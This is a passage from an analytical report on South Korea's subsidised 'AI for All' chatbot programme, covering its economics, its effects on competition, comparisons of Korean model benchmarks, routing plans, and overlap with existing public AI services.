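These add up to 69 billion won, more than the chip rent. So Kim Won-bae's conclusion is probably too pessimistic for a plain chatbot that a large company runs at today's costs, but it is much more convincing for agents. If each user needed five times as many tokens at the same price, the chip rent would be 283 billion won, and the same income would cover only about a quarter of it. Agents should also bring in more commissions, but those would have to grow very fast to cover the rest.

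Officials have said that operators may add advertising to specialised services and advanced functions. It is not clear that this includes the basic chatbot, where people will spend most of their time. If advertising can appear in only a third of conversations, the first row falls to 9 billion won. OpenAI's figure is also what it expects to earn, and it has far more users and data to offer advertisers than the operators do.

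A paid tier could cover the whole chip rent if 4.7% of monthly users paid 10,000 won a month. ChatGPT has a similar share of paying users, but they pay for OpenAI's strongest models, and an operator would have to offer something that the other two operators' free services do not. Paying customers also cost more to serve. President Lee has favoured a paid tier since the spring. At the May cabinet meeting, he suggested guaranteeing everyone a minimum and charging for upgraded features, and warned that many people might stop using the service if they had to start paying after getting used to free access. His doubts about free provision in December are consistent with this approach.

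Commissions suit Kakao and KT, whose partners already sell things. But a commission adds income only if the AI leads someone to make a booking they would not have made otherwise. Kakao earns nothing extra when someone asks the chatbot to book a table they would have booked through KakaoTalk anyway.

The AI service could help telecoms companies keep customers, a benefit that isn't counted in the service's revenue. A mobile customer paying 50,000 won a month brings in 600,000 won a year, as much as the chips cost for about 105 monthly users of the service. A telecoms company could therefore accept a loss on the chatbot if it kept even a few customers from leaving. But all three groups include a telecoms company, so much of any gain would come at the expense of the others. The effect is also weaker for SK Telecom because people can use its service without being its customers.

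User data may be worth more to the operators' model developers than to advertisers. Real conversations show where a Korean model fails, and companies would otherwise have to pay for some of this information. President Lee's proposed data dividend would require the operators or the state to share that value with users, adding a cost while the operators are looking for income.

The hardest test will come when the state withdraws its support. The planned 250 billion won a year amounts to about 83 billion for each operator, if they benefit equally from the money for agents. Chip rent makes up 57 billion of that share. *무료 AI 2500억원, 한국 경제에 무엇을 남길까* (정, 2026) began a three-part series in November for the news agency Newspim on the programme's economic value, effect on competition and sustainability. In the last part, 정 asked whether Korean AI would survive after government support ended.

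An operator that could not replace the money could charge for more functions, merge the service into an existing product or close it. Users who depended on the service for public benefits or official certificates would have the most to lose, and the government would find it hardest to withdraw from those functions. The state may therefore end up paying for them permanently, even if the general chatbot covers its own costs.

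### Companies outside the programme

State support for a free service also affects companies outside the programme. An operator in the programme gets about 17,000 won a year for each daily user, if use matches the ministry's estimate. A Korean startup with a million daily users and the same costs would have to pay that 17 billion won a year itself. It would also have to persuade people to use a product that does not come with KakaoTalk or their phone line.

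Lee (2026), in *If AI Is Given Away for Free, Who Will Build the Industry?*, describes a price barrier for startups. If the free service sets the standard for prices in Korea, a startup can charge only for something clearly better, and it has few chances to prove to investors that customers will pay. Lee welcomes free access as a basic right but criticizes the government for not saying which services will remain free and where companies can set prices without competing against a subsidy.

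This uncertainty may do more harm than the free chatbot. Most Koreans who use generative AI already use free versions of foreign services, so a startup selling a basic chatbot had poor prospects before AI for All. But the programme could also start offering for free what a more specialised company sells, such as tax advice or help with job applications, because all three operators have advertised services for small businesses and job seekers. Investors will be reluctant to finance such a company until they know which services the programme will offer for free.

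장 reported that people in the industry feared in July that a free national service would compete with private AI subscriptions, and that a few operators would collect most of the chips and user data. The data advantage could outlast the subsidies, because by 2030 the three groups could have four years of conversations with millions of Koreans, which a rival could not easily buy or reproduce.

The selection also favoured companies that were already large. ZDNet Korea reported that the presentation round gave 50 of 100 points for accessibility and plans to win users, 30 for quality, stability and security, and 20 for contributions to the Korean AI industry. This gives an advantage to a company with about 49 million messenger users. The weighting makes sense if the aim is to reach as many people as possible, but a smaller company with a better product had little chance of winning. The software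 company ESTsoft led one of the unsuccessful groups. If the support lasts five years, ESTsoft could be shut out of the programme until 2031 unless the ministry replaces an operator. None of the unsuccessful bidders seems to have formally complained of unfair competition. The published criticism comes mainly from columnists, academics and unnamed people in the industry.

Ko Byung-chul, a professor of computer engineering at Keimyung University, raised the issue again after parliament passed the budget, telling 김 that the state could erode the private market if it developed AI services or public chatbots itself. Ko would rather have public institutions buy commercial Korean services, so that startups gain customers they can cite to attract others. The objection applies only partly to AI for All, because private companies build and run the services. But the state still chooses which companies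 to support, and a startup that is not a partner of any group gains no customers from the plan.

The programme does offer some protection by requiring operators to send at least 30% of use to other companies' Korean models. If 10 million daily users each need 18,000 tokens a day, that share would be worth about 20 billion won a year at 1,000 won per million tokens, or 69 billion at 3,500 won. However, the rule does not reserve this money for small companies. Kakao could probably meet it with LG's EXAONE alone.

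The 50 billion won for agents could do more for smaller developers, since they would not have to build a chatbot or find millions of users first. Kim and Han described the planned platforms as open, allowing Korean AI companies to develop agents with public data and connect them. Whether this works will depend on terms the ministry and the operators have not published, such as the commission on each sale and whether an operator may favour its own agent. In the second part of the Newspim series, 정 asked whether the market was still open. For agent developers, that will depend largely on the operators, because they decide which agent appears when someone asks for a doctor's appointment or a loan.

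## Whether Korean models are good enough

People can already use ChatGPT and other foreign chatbots for free, so the number of people who use AI for All will depend on how good its answers are. At the ministry's figure of 17,000 won a year per daily user, a weak service with 3 million daily users would need chips worth 51 billion won a year, and a good one with 15 million would need 255 billion. But the state plans to spend 170 billion won on chips in 2027 regardless of how many people use the service, so the weak service would be worse value, at about 57,000 won per daily user.

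The services don't have to match the best model in the world. Most Koreans who use AI are on free versions with usage limits, so a Korean chatbot that answers everyday questions roughly as well, without the limits, could attract many of them. Agents that make bookings, submit applications and send payments will need better models, because a payment error does more harm than a badly worded answer.

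### The national foundation model project

Most of the large models behind the services come from a separate government competition, the national foundation model project. The ministry gives teams of Korean companies GPUs to train their own models. After each evaluation, it drops the weakest team or teams and concentrates the GPUs on the rest.

Five groups took part in the first round, which ended in January 2026. The Korea Times (2026) reported that LG AI Research said its model K-EXAONE had come first in 10 of 13 benchmarks. Naver Cloud and NC AI left after that round. Motif Technologies, a startup with about 30 developers, then joined LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the startup Upstage for the second round.

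The second round, in August, scored each team out of 100. The ministry published averages and gaps but not individual teams' scores, according to *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)* (안, 2026).

| Part of the evaluation | Points available | Average of the four teams | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Experts | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 |

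Of the 40 benchmark points, 25 depended on the Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests into one score and is run by Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models. The other 15 depended on tests by the National Information Society Agency, a public body. Seo reported on 13 August that Motif 3 scored 47 on the index, Upstage's Solar Open 2 scored 37, SK Telecom's A.X K2 scored 35 and LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 31.

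Five days later the ministry dropped Motif. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung said Motif 3 had done remarkably well on the global benchmark but worse than the others on usability, according to 정 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인] 독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다*. The ministry had recruited 200 people from their teens to their sixties, in proportion to the population, to try the four models over four days, according to 안 (2026), in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 독파모 2차평가 눈앞...무엇을 '평가' 해야 하나*.

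The scoring rules made this result possible. If the ministry converted the index directly to a 25-point scale, Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index was worth 25 × 0.16 = 4 points. That equals the whole gap in the benchmark part, so the agency's own tests may have barely separated the teams. The users' ratings differed by 5 points, enough to offset the advantage from the best benchmark result.

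Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University defends the decision in 이 (2026), in *[시론] 독파모 2차 평가를 보고...남은 과제는*, arguing that benchmarks have no real users and that developers start to train for a test once it becomes a target. Lee also points out that the index does not directly test Korean law, administration or culture, and that Motif 3 has little record in large commercial services.

But Lee also wants usability measured in reproducible numbers, such as response time and the cost of serving users, rather than by a vote on impressions. In *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026), Park Seung-hee, a vice president of Nara Knowledge Information, says that usability also depends on the interface and tools around a model, so evaluators should record exactly which system people tried. Park's point weakens the case against using Motif 3 in AI for All, where the operators build the interface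 and tools themselves.

SK Telecom and KT both plan to use Motif's models despite the decision. Motif will probably find it harder to develop the next version, because the ministry has promised additional B200s only to the three remaining teams. Their third evaluation is due in early 2027, within months of AI for All's launch. Kim Jang-hyun, a professor at Sungkyunkwan University, said the ministry should set concrete usability targets beforehand if it wants companies to accept the result.

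### How independent the models are

The first round included a dispute over whether teams had trained their models from scratch. Naver had used an image-reading component from Alibaba's Qwen, including its trained weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The ministry decided that this did not meet its standard of independence. This also matters for AI for All, because only independently trained models count towards the first half of its quota.

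In the strictest sense, training a model "from scratch" means that every weight starts as a random number. Solar Open 2 doesn't meet that definition, because Upstage copied 5.69 billion of the model's 250 billion parameters, or 2.3%, from its previous model. In a trial on a slightly smaller model, copying weights this way reduced the training text needed to reach a given accuracy by 42%, according to Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). Since the copied weights were Upstage's own, the model does not depend on a foreign developer in the way Naver's did.

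A company that trains its own weights can also use foreign data and designs. SK Telecom trained A.X K2 from scratch, but the English part of its training text came mainly from a collection published by Nvidia. Some of the rest was artificial text that SK Telecom generated with its own models and with stronger open models, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report*. The model's method for handling long texts builds on one that DeepSeek published. None of this lets a foreign company switch the model off, and that protection is probably the kind of independence that matters most to a public service. But SK Telecom's progress still depends partly on what foreign developers choose to publish.

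### Tests in Korean

Korean models do best on tests of Korean language and knowledge, but their lead is small. The table combines results from SK Telecom's and Upstage's reports. KMMLU-Pro uses questions from professional licensing exams, CLIcK covers Korean language and culture, and KoBALT tests linguistic knowledge.

| Test | A.X K2 | Solar Open 2 | DeepSeek V4 Flash (China) | GLM-5.1 (China) | GPT-5.4 mini (US) |
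|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMMLU-Pro | 80.5 | 78.4 | 78.8 | 76.5 | 78.1 |
| CLIcK | 91.6 | 90.7 | 89.6 | 88.8 | 89.6 |
| KoBALT | 73.0 | Not given | 75.3 | 72.0 | Not given |

The companies ran these tests themselves, but both also tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, and their scores for it differ by 0.1 points on KMMLU-Pro and 0.4 on CLIcK. Differences in their test set-ups therefore probably didn't distort the comparison much.

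The results do not show how Korean models compare with the best American ones. GPT-5.4 mini is a small, fast model, and both reports appeared before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. A flagship model would probably match or beat the Korean models on these tests, because a small one comes within 2.4 points of A.X K2.

In a blind test on 835 turns of Korean conversation, evaluators preferred Solar Open 2's answer in 44.1% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Flash's in 26.6%. Solar did best on honesty, safety and choosing whose perspective to take on disputed Korean issues, and the two models were about even on usability. Comparing answers in conversation is closer to how people use a chatbot, so this is better evidence than exam scores that Korean models have an advantage in Korean, although Solar's developer, Upstage, ran the test and chose the opponent.

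Upstage also built a Korean office-work test with 170 tasks, such as preparing a report for a financial regulator, drawn from 58 occupations. Solar Open 2 scored 86.8, almost the same as the much larger DeepSeek V4 Pro at 86.9 and far above GPT-5.4 mini at 59.4. But Upstage trained the model on artificial Korean office tasks it had generated, so this test probably overstates the model's advantage.

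Less is known about the other models. In March, K-EXAONE's first version scored 71.9 on a test of Korean knowledge, KT's Mi:dm K 2.5 Pro scored 71.6, and the first Solar Open scored 65.8, according to Wizwand's *Knowledge on Ko-Sovereign*. If KT's current model is at least as good as Mi:dm K 2.5 Pro, KT could use it for everyday factual questions without giving up much quality.

### Reasoning, coding and agents

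The results are more uneven on harder tasks. The next table shows percentages, except for GDPval, an office-work test that ranks models by comparing their work in pairs. Artificial Analysis supplied the GDPval, Terminal-Bench and τ³-Bench scores in SK Telecom's report. The Solar Open 2 scores come from Upstage.

| Test | Task | A.X K2 | Solar Open 2 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
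| AIME 2026 | Contest mathematics | 97.1 | 95.7 | 96.7 | 95.4 | 95.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | 85.6 | 86.3 | 89.4 | 86.8 | 91.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 27.8 | 28.8 | 32.1 | 28.0 | 35.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 36.0 | Not given | 61.8 | 61.8 | 65.9 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts in up to ten searches | 9.3 | Not given | 16.8 | 29.1 | 21.5 |
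| τ³-Bench Banking | Bank customer service with software tools | 13.0 | 19.6 | 22.9 | 11.5 | 20.6 |
| GDPval | Office work, rating | 1031 | 1128 | 1189 | 1257 | 1190 |

A.X K2 is excellent at mathematics and close to the others on science, but its results on tasks with many steps are mixed. Its 98.0 on τ²-Bench Telecom was the best score in SK Telecom's comparison, and it also beat GLM-5.1 on the related banking test, which is newer and harder. It was well behind the best models on command-line tasks, web research and office work. It trailed GLM-5.1 by 226 points on GDPval, a gap at which judges would be expected to prefer GLM-5.1's work about 79% of the time. SK Telecom says it gave the model only limited training for such tasks, so a later version could improve quickly.

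A.X K2's score of 9.3% on BrowseComp is a concern because SK Telecom's chatbot will combine a model with search. The score suggests that A.X K2 is not good at deciding what to search for next when the first attempt finds nothing. It does not mean that the service will usually fail, because BrowseComp's questions are much harder than a question about a pharmacy's opening hours. On AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge and whether a model invents answers, A.X K2 scored 39.6, close to the highest score in the comparison, 42.3.

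Small differences in reliability add up when an agent takes many steps. A model that gets 98% of steps right completes a ten-step task without an error about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰), while one that gets 95% right does so about 60% of the time. Most people would not notice the difference in a single answer, but an agent that fills in ten-step benefit applications would fail more than twice as often with the weaker model.

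서 reported that a preview version of Motif 3 scored 44 on the index in July, the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro and behind two other Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. A newer version of the small DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 50 at about $0.03 per task, according to the software developer Willison, and xAI's Grok 4.5 was among the models that scored higher. The best Korean model was therefore slightly behind a cheap Chinese one, and A.X K2 was 15 points behind it.

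These numbers aren't comparable with scores from other months, because Artificial Analysis keeps changing the tests. In June it moved the index towards tasks for agents (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The first K-EXAONE scored 32 in January but 22 on the version used in August (Artificial Analysis, *K-EXAONE vs K2-V2*). K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 31 in August, so it improved on the first model by nine points, even though its score is slightly lower than the first model's in January.

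The index changed again in the autumn, to a fifth version with harder office, programming and science tasks. Artificial Analysis' *A.X-K2* now gives the model a score of 9, almost certainly on this version. The median for comparable open models is 23. France's Mistral Large 4 scored 26 in early November, according to Raschka (2026), who warns that scores from different versions can reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second that month, so A.X K2 must trail the leading American models by more than the 14 points between it and the median.

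The fifth version is still mainly an English-language test, and Artificial Analysis measures multilingual ability separately. Programming and science each make up a quarter of the score, and few people will ask a phone chatbot to do either. The low score is a poor guide to how well a chatbot will write a recipe or a letter to a landlord, but a much better guide to how well the agents planned for 2027 will work.

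### Small models, large models and routing

Nam objected that a model light enough to serve everyone might not handle difficult requests. Among the Korean models, this trade-off is weaker than it sounds, because the one that scored highest on the index is also one of the lightest to run. Motif 3 uses about 13 billion active parameters per token and scored 47, Solar Open 2 uses 15 billion and scored 37, and A.X K2 uses 33 billion and scored 35. Switching from A.X K2 to Motif 3 could cut computation per token by more than half and, judging by the index, give better answers.

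Even with a single model, difficult questions cost more because the model has to reason before it answers. A.X K2's operator can turn reasoning on or off for each request. In the March test of Korean knowledge, K-EXAONE lost only 2.9 points without reasoning and Mi:dm lost 2.0. Turning reasoning off for simple factual questions would therefore save many tokens with little loss of quality. With reasoning on, A.X K2 used 140 million tokens to complete the index, compared with a median of 104 million across models.

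Routing lets an operator make this choice automatically. A small program called a router reads each request, estimates the task's type and difficulty, and picks a model and a mode. It might send a question about a pharmacy to a small model with search, and a tax question to a large model that reasons first. A photo has to go to a model that accepts images, which rules out A.X K2.

An example with invented but plausible numbers shows what a router can achieve. Of 100 questions, 80 are easy and 20 are hard. A small model gets 95% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones right. A large model gets 97% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones right, but needs five times as much computation per question.

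| Set-up | Correct answers out of 100 | Computation (small model only = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 84 | 100 |
| Large model only | 94 | 500 |
| Router that always recognises hard questions | 92 | 180 |
| Router that misses a quarter of the hard questions | 90 | 160 |

Even the imperfect router provides most of the benefit of the large model with a third of the computation. But its mistakes are all on hard questions, where people are most likely to go back to ChatGPT. In practice, the router also has to estimate difficulty from a few words, and a short question about inheritance can be harder than a long one about a holiday.

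KT has described its routing plans in the most detail. It will divide the work among Upstage's Solar, Motif, Saltlux's Lucia, NC AI's Varco and its own Mi:dm based on what each does well, such as reasoning, long texts or images, according to 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] 국민 AI, 10월 예고편 나온다…'모두의 AI' 베타 첫선*. KT calls the system a "token factory" and wants it to use tokens at least 20% more efficiently, according to 김 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 16일 정부 첫 점검…SKT·KT·카카오가 꺼낸 승부수는*. That saving would be useful, but much smaller than the one in the example above. KT may be counting only tokens, in which case the lower cost per token of small models would add to the saving.

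SK Telecom plans to combine A.X K2 with models from Upstage, LG and Motif, ZDNet Korea reported in September. Kakao has named only its own Kanana and LG's K-EXAONE, so it has fewer specialised models to choose from. K-EXAONE 2.0 also had the lowest index score of the four in August.

Korean models also need fewer tokens to write Korean, an advantage that the benchmarks do not show. Their tokenizers, which split text into tokens, fit more Korean into each one. On general Korean text, Solar Open 2 fits 5.40 bytes into a token, against 4.36 for the best foreign model that Upstage tested, so it needs about 19% fewer tokens for the same text. On Korean office tasks, SK Telecom's tokenizer needs about 17% fewer tokens than the best foreign one. For a service that will mostly write Korean, this reduces the computing needed for each answer.

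### What the closed beta has involved

The operators presented their plans in Seoul on 14 October, two days before the closed beta began. SK Telecom explained how its AI would phone a restaurant from the user's own number, introduce itself as an AI agent and ask about a table, parking or whether dogs are allowed. KT showed its product comparisons on Danawa, and Kakao showed a marketplace for agents from outside developers.

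The beta started with simpler functions. SK Telecom and Kakao planned to begin with basic chatbots. KT's first version focused on questions about weather, daily life, shares, people and entertainment, according to 안. In mid-October, SK Telecom was still developing its phone agent and other functions that act for the user.

The operators also had to address privacy and safety. SK Telecom was considering asking users to consent again before a booking or payment and to authenticate payments separately. Kakao was preparing checks to stop outside agents from reading personal data without permission. In late November, NIPA and the three groups were still discussing privacy protection and safeguards, 최 and 윤 reported. These plans and discussions do not show how often the chatbots gave wrong or unsafe answers.

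In late September, SK Telecom still planned for its December service to include some agents that carry out tasks, but the launch version will now be mostly a chatbot. This is probably good for quality, because the first version will rely on what the Korean models do best.

The headline of 송's 1 December report included the claim that the services had reached 90% of the performance of paid versions. Any such figure depends heavily on the test. A.X K2 reaches 94% of Kimi K2.6's score on GPQA Diamond, 77% on Humanity's Last Exam and 55% on Terminal-Bench. The testers were also an unusual group because they worked at participating companies and public institutions, and many had a reason to want the service to do well. The number of people who come back in January after trying it once will be a better measure.

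### The operators' case for convenience

The operators admit that foreign models are stronger. At the September briefing, Kakao's vice president Kim Se-woong said it might be hard for now to beat American companies' tools on performance alone, according to iNews24's transcript. Kim wants to compete by offering a "convenient AI" that people find useful in daily life. In October, KT's Lee Hong-chul called the quality of foreign services very good but said they rarely lead to the practical steps people need to take. SK Telecom's Yoon Hyun-sang said global companies were changing so fast that his company was following them, so SK Telecom wants to release features quickly and improve them once customers respond.

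This is a reasonable strategy for many everyday tasks. Even a stronger model cannot issue a Korean official certificate without a connection to the government's systems, or give the current price of a flat without access to current listings. A weaker model that reads the right page will answer a question about last week's change to a housing subsidy better than a stronger one that relies on old training data. KT's Lee Jin-hyung said general search and conversation would not be enough to attract users, so the company brought Daum into its group to provide up-to-date Korean information.

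Convenience also can't make up for weak answers indefinitely. If the chatbot finds the right page but gets an exception to the rule wrong, the user may miss a payment. Kakao wants to go beyond explaining procedures and help people through every step until they receive a document or scholarship, but errors add up over several steps. The advantage in local data might also shrink if foreign companies sign agreements with the same Korean shops and websites.

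Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told the operators in September that AI for All would have failed if it was not clearly different from foreign AI. He also warned that people could be badly disappointed by their first experience if the services resembled what the telecoms and internet companies already offered. By Bae's standard, a Korean chatbot that is almost as good as ChatGPT would not be enough, even if it were free and unlimited.

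### The government's plan for better models

To address the performance gap, the government's 2027 budget proposal set aside 5.59 trillion won for leading AI models and technology, about 22 times the 250 billion won for AI for All. This includes 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 next-generation GPUs and 800 billion won for about a trillion tokens of high-quality training data, 서 reported.

Critics say the foundation model project cannot keep up with the leading developers because it divides chips among several companies for too long. The government is considering linking the project, after the third evaluation, to a new programme for frontier models, the most capable class. That would let it concentrate its chips on fewer teams, but choosing the wrong teams would then do more harm. If the programme had started after the second round, it might have left out the team with the highest index score.

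More chips would probably help. SK Telecom had gathered 16.2 trillion tokens of possible training text for A.X K2, but had enough chips and time to use only about half. The training run took roughly 36,000 chip-days. Ten thousand chips of the same speed could do the same work in under four days, and the new ones should be faster.

Chips are only part of the explanation. Motif built Motif 3 in about five months with some 700 GPUs from the state, and the model scored 12 points higher on the index than SK Telecom's much larger one. This suggests that skill and good training data can make up for a large shortage of chips. In July the company estimated that it was three to five months behind the leading models, which was optimistic when compared with the best closed models.

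The new chips will come too late to affect the launch. Even if the government gets them early in 2027, developers will need months to install them, train a model and test it, and their competitors will improve in the meantime. The agents are due from 2027, so operators will have to start with improved versions of the current models.

### How much the quota limits quality

The quota for Korean models seems loose enough to do a chatbot little harm. If it limits foreign models to 20% of requests, an operator could still send them every hard question in the example above. Foreign models have their largest lead in programming, which is a small part of everyday use, at about 4% of messages in ChatGPT's usage data.

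The limit would matter more for agents, especially if the ministry counted tokens. In the tests, A.X K2 trailed the best Chinese models by the widest margins on some agent tasks. Keeping to the quota could therefore give people an agent that fails more often, unless Korean models improve by the time agents become common.

The operators may use foreign models less than the quota allows, because the state does not pay for that use. SK Telecom, KT and Kakao have publicly named only Korean models for their services. If they keep to these, the quality of AI for All will depend almost entirely on Korean models.

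The requirement to use other Korean companies' models could improve the answers. It gives SK Telecom a reason to send at least 30% of its work to models such as Motif 3 and Solar Open 2, which both scored higher than A.X K2 in August and need less computation. Kakao already has K-EXAONE to meet the requirement, so it has less reason to look further. But it could still add Solar or Motif under the quota, and it may have the most to gain from a better model because KakaoTalk reaches so many people.

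## Whether a state-backed service is needed

Even if AI for All is affordable and good, it may add little to what people already have. ChatGPT and its rivals have free versions, about 23 million Koreans use generative AI, and the state already runs AI services that issue documents and book public facilities. If AI for All offers little more than these, it might mostly spend public money on moving people from one free chatbot to another.

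### How many people already use AI

The 23 million figure seems to come from the ministry's 2025 internet survey, which covered 50,750 people aged three and over. DigitalToday reported that 44.5% of them had used generative AI, up from 33.3% a year earlier. Some may have tried it only once or twice, so there were probably fewer than 23 million regular users at the time. The number has probably reached that level since, because ChatGPT alone had an estimated 23.45 million monthly users in Korea, according to TechRadar's *‘Other governments will be watching this closely’*.

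Other surveys give very different results. Son put the share at 38.9% for 2025, using a panel survey by the Korea Information Society Development Institute and a government committee. Microsoft put it at 40.6% in June 2026 (조, 2026, *MS “韓 생성형 AI 사용률 40% 첫 돌파…세계 12위로 상승*). In October the advertising company Incross found that eight in ten people used generative AI (홍, 2026, *국민 10명 중 8명 AI 쓴다...유료 결제는 4명 중 1명꼴*), but its survey of 2,000 people aged 15 to 69 left out the oldest residents, who use AI least.

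The government has also said that about a third of the population does not use AI, 장 reported. This figure probably counts AI of every kind, because 67% of people in the ministry's survey had used some AI service, for example at home or in transport. A much larger share, 55.5%, had never used generative AI.

### Who does not use it, and why

Use of generative AI varies most by age. In the ministry's survey, 75.3% of people in their twenties had used it, compared with 14.3% of those in their sixties and 4.9% of those aged 70 or over, according to NewsTomato's *생성형 AI 경험률 60대 14% 그쳐…KT, 은퇴자 활용 AI 교육 확대* (2026). In a survey of 5,500 adults in Seoul, 63.9% of those under 55 had used it, compared with 12.2% of older residents, according to The Korea Times' *AI use triples among Seoul residents, but generational divide persists* (2026).

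Price cannot explain most of this, because older people could also use ChatGPT for free. Among people who had not used generative AI, 49.5% cited a lack of interest or need. About a quarter of non-users over 60 said they did not know how to use it. If Korea has roughly 8 million people in their sixties and 7 million aged 70 or over, that quarter is about 3.5 million people who might start if someone showed them how.

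Price matters more to people who already use AI. In an October poll of 802 adults, 51% named cost as a drawback of generative AI and 36% were unwilling to pay for it, according to 안 and 최 (2026), in *[아이!써치] ②소비자 64% "생성형 AI, 답변 부정확"⋯결제는 '月 2만원 미만' 최다*. The poll used an online panel in which 42% already paid for AI, so it probably overrepresented keen users.

Occupation gives some indication of income, and the ministry found that paid subscriptions were most common among professionals and managers, at 20.6%, compared with 7.9% overall. This supports the government's worry that better-off people get better AI, although employers may pay for some of these subscriptions. A free service without limits would therefore help students who keep reaching the limit on free accounts more than pensioners who have never used a chatbot.

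Pensioners may benefit more from an easier way to use AI. In the Seoul survey, 71.7% of older residents had used digital kiosks, but nearly two-thirds of older residents had serious difficulty with them. They complained of confusing menus and pressure from people queuing behind them. SK Telecom's phone service avoids both problems. Training could also help. NewsTomato reports that the government is expanding its AI learning centres and that KT is training older people as instructors.

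The operators will also have to make the services better known. In an October survey, only one in ten respondents knew what AI for All involved, according to 윤 (2026), in *챗GPT·제미나이에 익숙한데"… 인지도·품질 신뢰에 달렸다[모두의 AI, 기대와 현실]*.

If the programme's main purpose is to bring in new users, its cost per newcomer matters more than its cost per user. If the services reach 10 million daily users in 2027, the planned 250 billion won comes to 125,000 won per newcomer if one in five had never used generative AI before, and 500,000 won if only one in twenty had not.

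### What the free versions withhold

Free accounts mainly restrict how much people can use the best models. OpenAI's 2025 limit of ten messages every five hours would rarely have affected someone who sends four a day. People who reach a limit can also switch to another company's free chatbot. Unlimited use is therefore most valuable to a minority of heavy users who cannot or will not pay.

Kim and Han reported that the government also wants AI for All to guarantee people access if foreign companies raise their prices or restrict use. TechRadar likewise points out that private companies decide whether to keep offering free versions.

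If free versions were withdrawn and all 21 million Koreans who use them had to buy ChatGPT's Go plan at its January price of 15,000 won a month, they would pay about 3.8 trillion won a year. The state's 250 billion won is 6.6% of that. By this rough calculation, protection against losing free access would alone justify the programme's cost if the chance of losing it were above 6.6% a year and the Korean services were a full substitute.

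This overstates the potential loss, because many people would rather stop using AI than pay. If the average loss were only a quarter as large, the chance of losing free access would have to be about 26% a year. The free versions are unlikely to all disappear at once while several companies compete for users. Tighter limits or more advertising are more likely, but would do less harm.

The government could also have waited to set up a service until foreign companies restricted access. AI for All will have taken only five months from the opening of the tender to its launch, so a later emergency service might also be quick to set up. But the schedule was possible because Korean companies already had their own models and chatbots, which they may not keep improving without customers.

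### Overlap with other public services

Several government projects use AI to help people deal with the state.

| Service | Responsible | Main functions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI National Secretary | Interior Ministry, with Naver and Kakao | About 100 kinds of document and 1,200 kinds of public-facility booking | In use |
| AI Government24 | Interior Ministry | AI help on the government's online services portal | Pilot from March 2026; voice agent for documents planned for around the end of the year |
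| Combined AI National Secretary | Interior Ministry | One personalised window for Government24, National Secretary and benefit alerts | Planned for 2027 |
| AI for All public-service agent | Science ministry, with the three operators | Train bookings and guidance on benefits | Planned for 2027 |

The figures for the AI National Secretary come from the newspaper Seoul Shinmun, and 박 (2026) describes the plan for a combined service in *복지·세금도 AI가 24시간 상담…2027년 ‘AI국민비서’ 도입*. The Interior Ministry also plans round-the-clock AI advice on welfare, safety, tax, farming, and food and medicines. 최 reported that the AI Government24 pilot had 28.48 million cumulative users in about three months. That would be more than half the population, so the figure probably counts many people more than once.

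The National Assembly Budget Office, which analyses public spending for parliament, has named AI for All, the AI National Secretary and an integrated AI platform for civil petitions as similar projects, iNews24 reported in November. Official documents show the overlap. SK Telecom plans to offer 83 kinds of certificate, while the AI National Secretary already handles about 100 kinds of document. Kakao carries the AI National Secretary and is also preparing its own AI for All service, so KakaoTalk users may find two assistants with some of the same functions.

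This overlap need not waste much money. Kim and Han reported that AI for All's public-service agent would work with the Interior Ministry's secretary service. If both use the same connections to government databases, AI for All mainly adds more ways to reach them, such as SK Telecom's phone line. The waste would be greater if each ministry built and maintained its own connections, or if people could not tell which assistant to use for what.

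Parliament has also argued over separate funding for a team that the science ministry set up in July to develop public AI services in-house. Kim Se-woong, a former Kakao vice president, heads the team. It advertised 26 posts for AI specialists but expected to fill only seven, according to budget documents that iNews24 obtained. The opposition wanted to cut the team's entire 2027 operating budget of 6.77 billion won, about 2.7% of what the government proposed for AI for All. On 17 November a budget subcommittee postponed its decision, and it is unclear what happened to the money in the final budget.

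The two disputes are linked because the Budget Office wrote that AI for All's public-service agent seemed to be the project most similar to what the in-house team was developing. The opposition lawmaker Kim Jang-gyeom cited such overlaps as a reason not to fund the team, saying that the government was already working with private companies. His criticism therefore does not show that the opposition wants to cut AI for All.

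Ko Byung-chul's argument that the state should buy commercial AI rather than build public chatbots also applies most directly to the in-house team. 김 reported that Ko wants the state to be the first customer of Korean AI companies. AI for All subsidises three companies to serve the general public, so the state is not an ordinary customer. An ordinary customer, such as a city buying a chatbot for its benefits office, can specify what it needs and choose another supplier if the product fails.

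President Lee's idea of giving people coupons would be closer to Ko's proposal, because operators would earn more by attracting customers. But coupons would still leave out public institutions, which could give developers customers without requiring millions of people to switch chatbots.

An industry official suggested to 장 in July that the government add Korean models to apps and portals people already use instead of creating a new service. The operators have largely done this by using KakaoTalk, Daum and ordinary phone calls.

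### The government's case

The government defends AI for All both as a cheaper chatbot and as a way to share the benefits of AI. Bae told the July fiscal strategy meeting that building infrastructure would not by itself make Korea an AI power, and that everyone should share the benefits in an "AI basic society", the Electronic Times reported. Bae has also compared the service to the calculator and the computer, as a tool people will need for work, study and daily life. Officials warn that unequal access could widen economic and social divides, Han reported.

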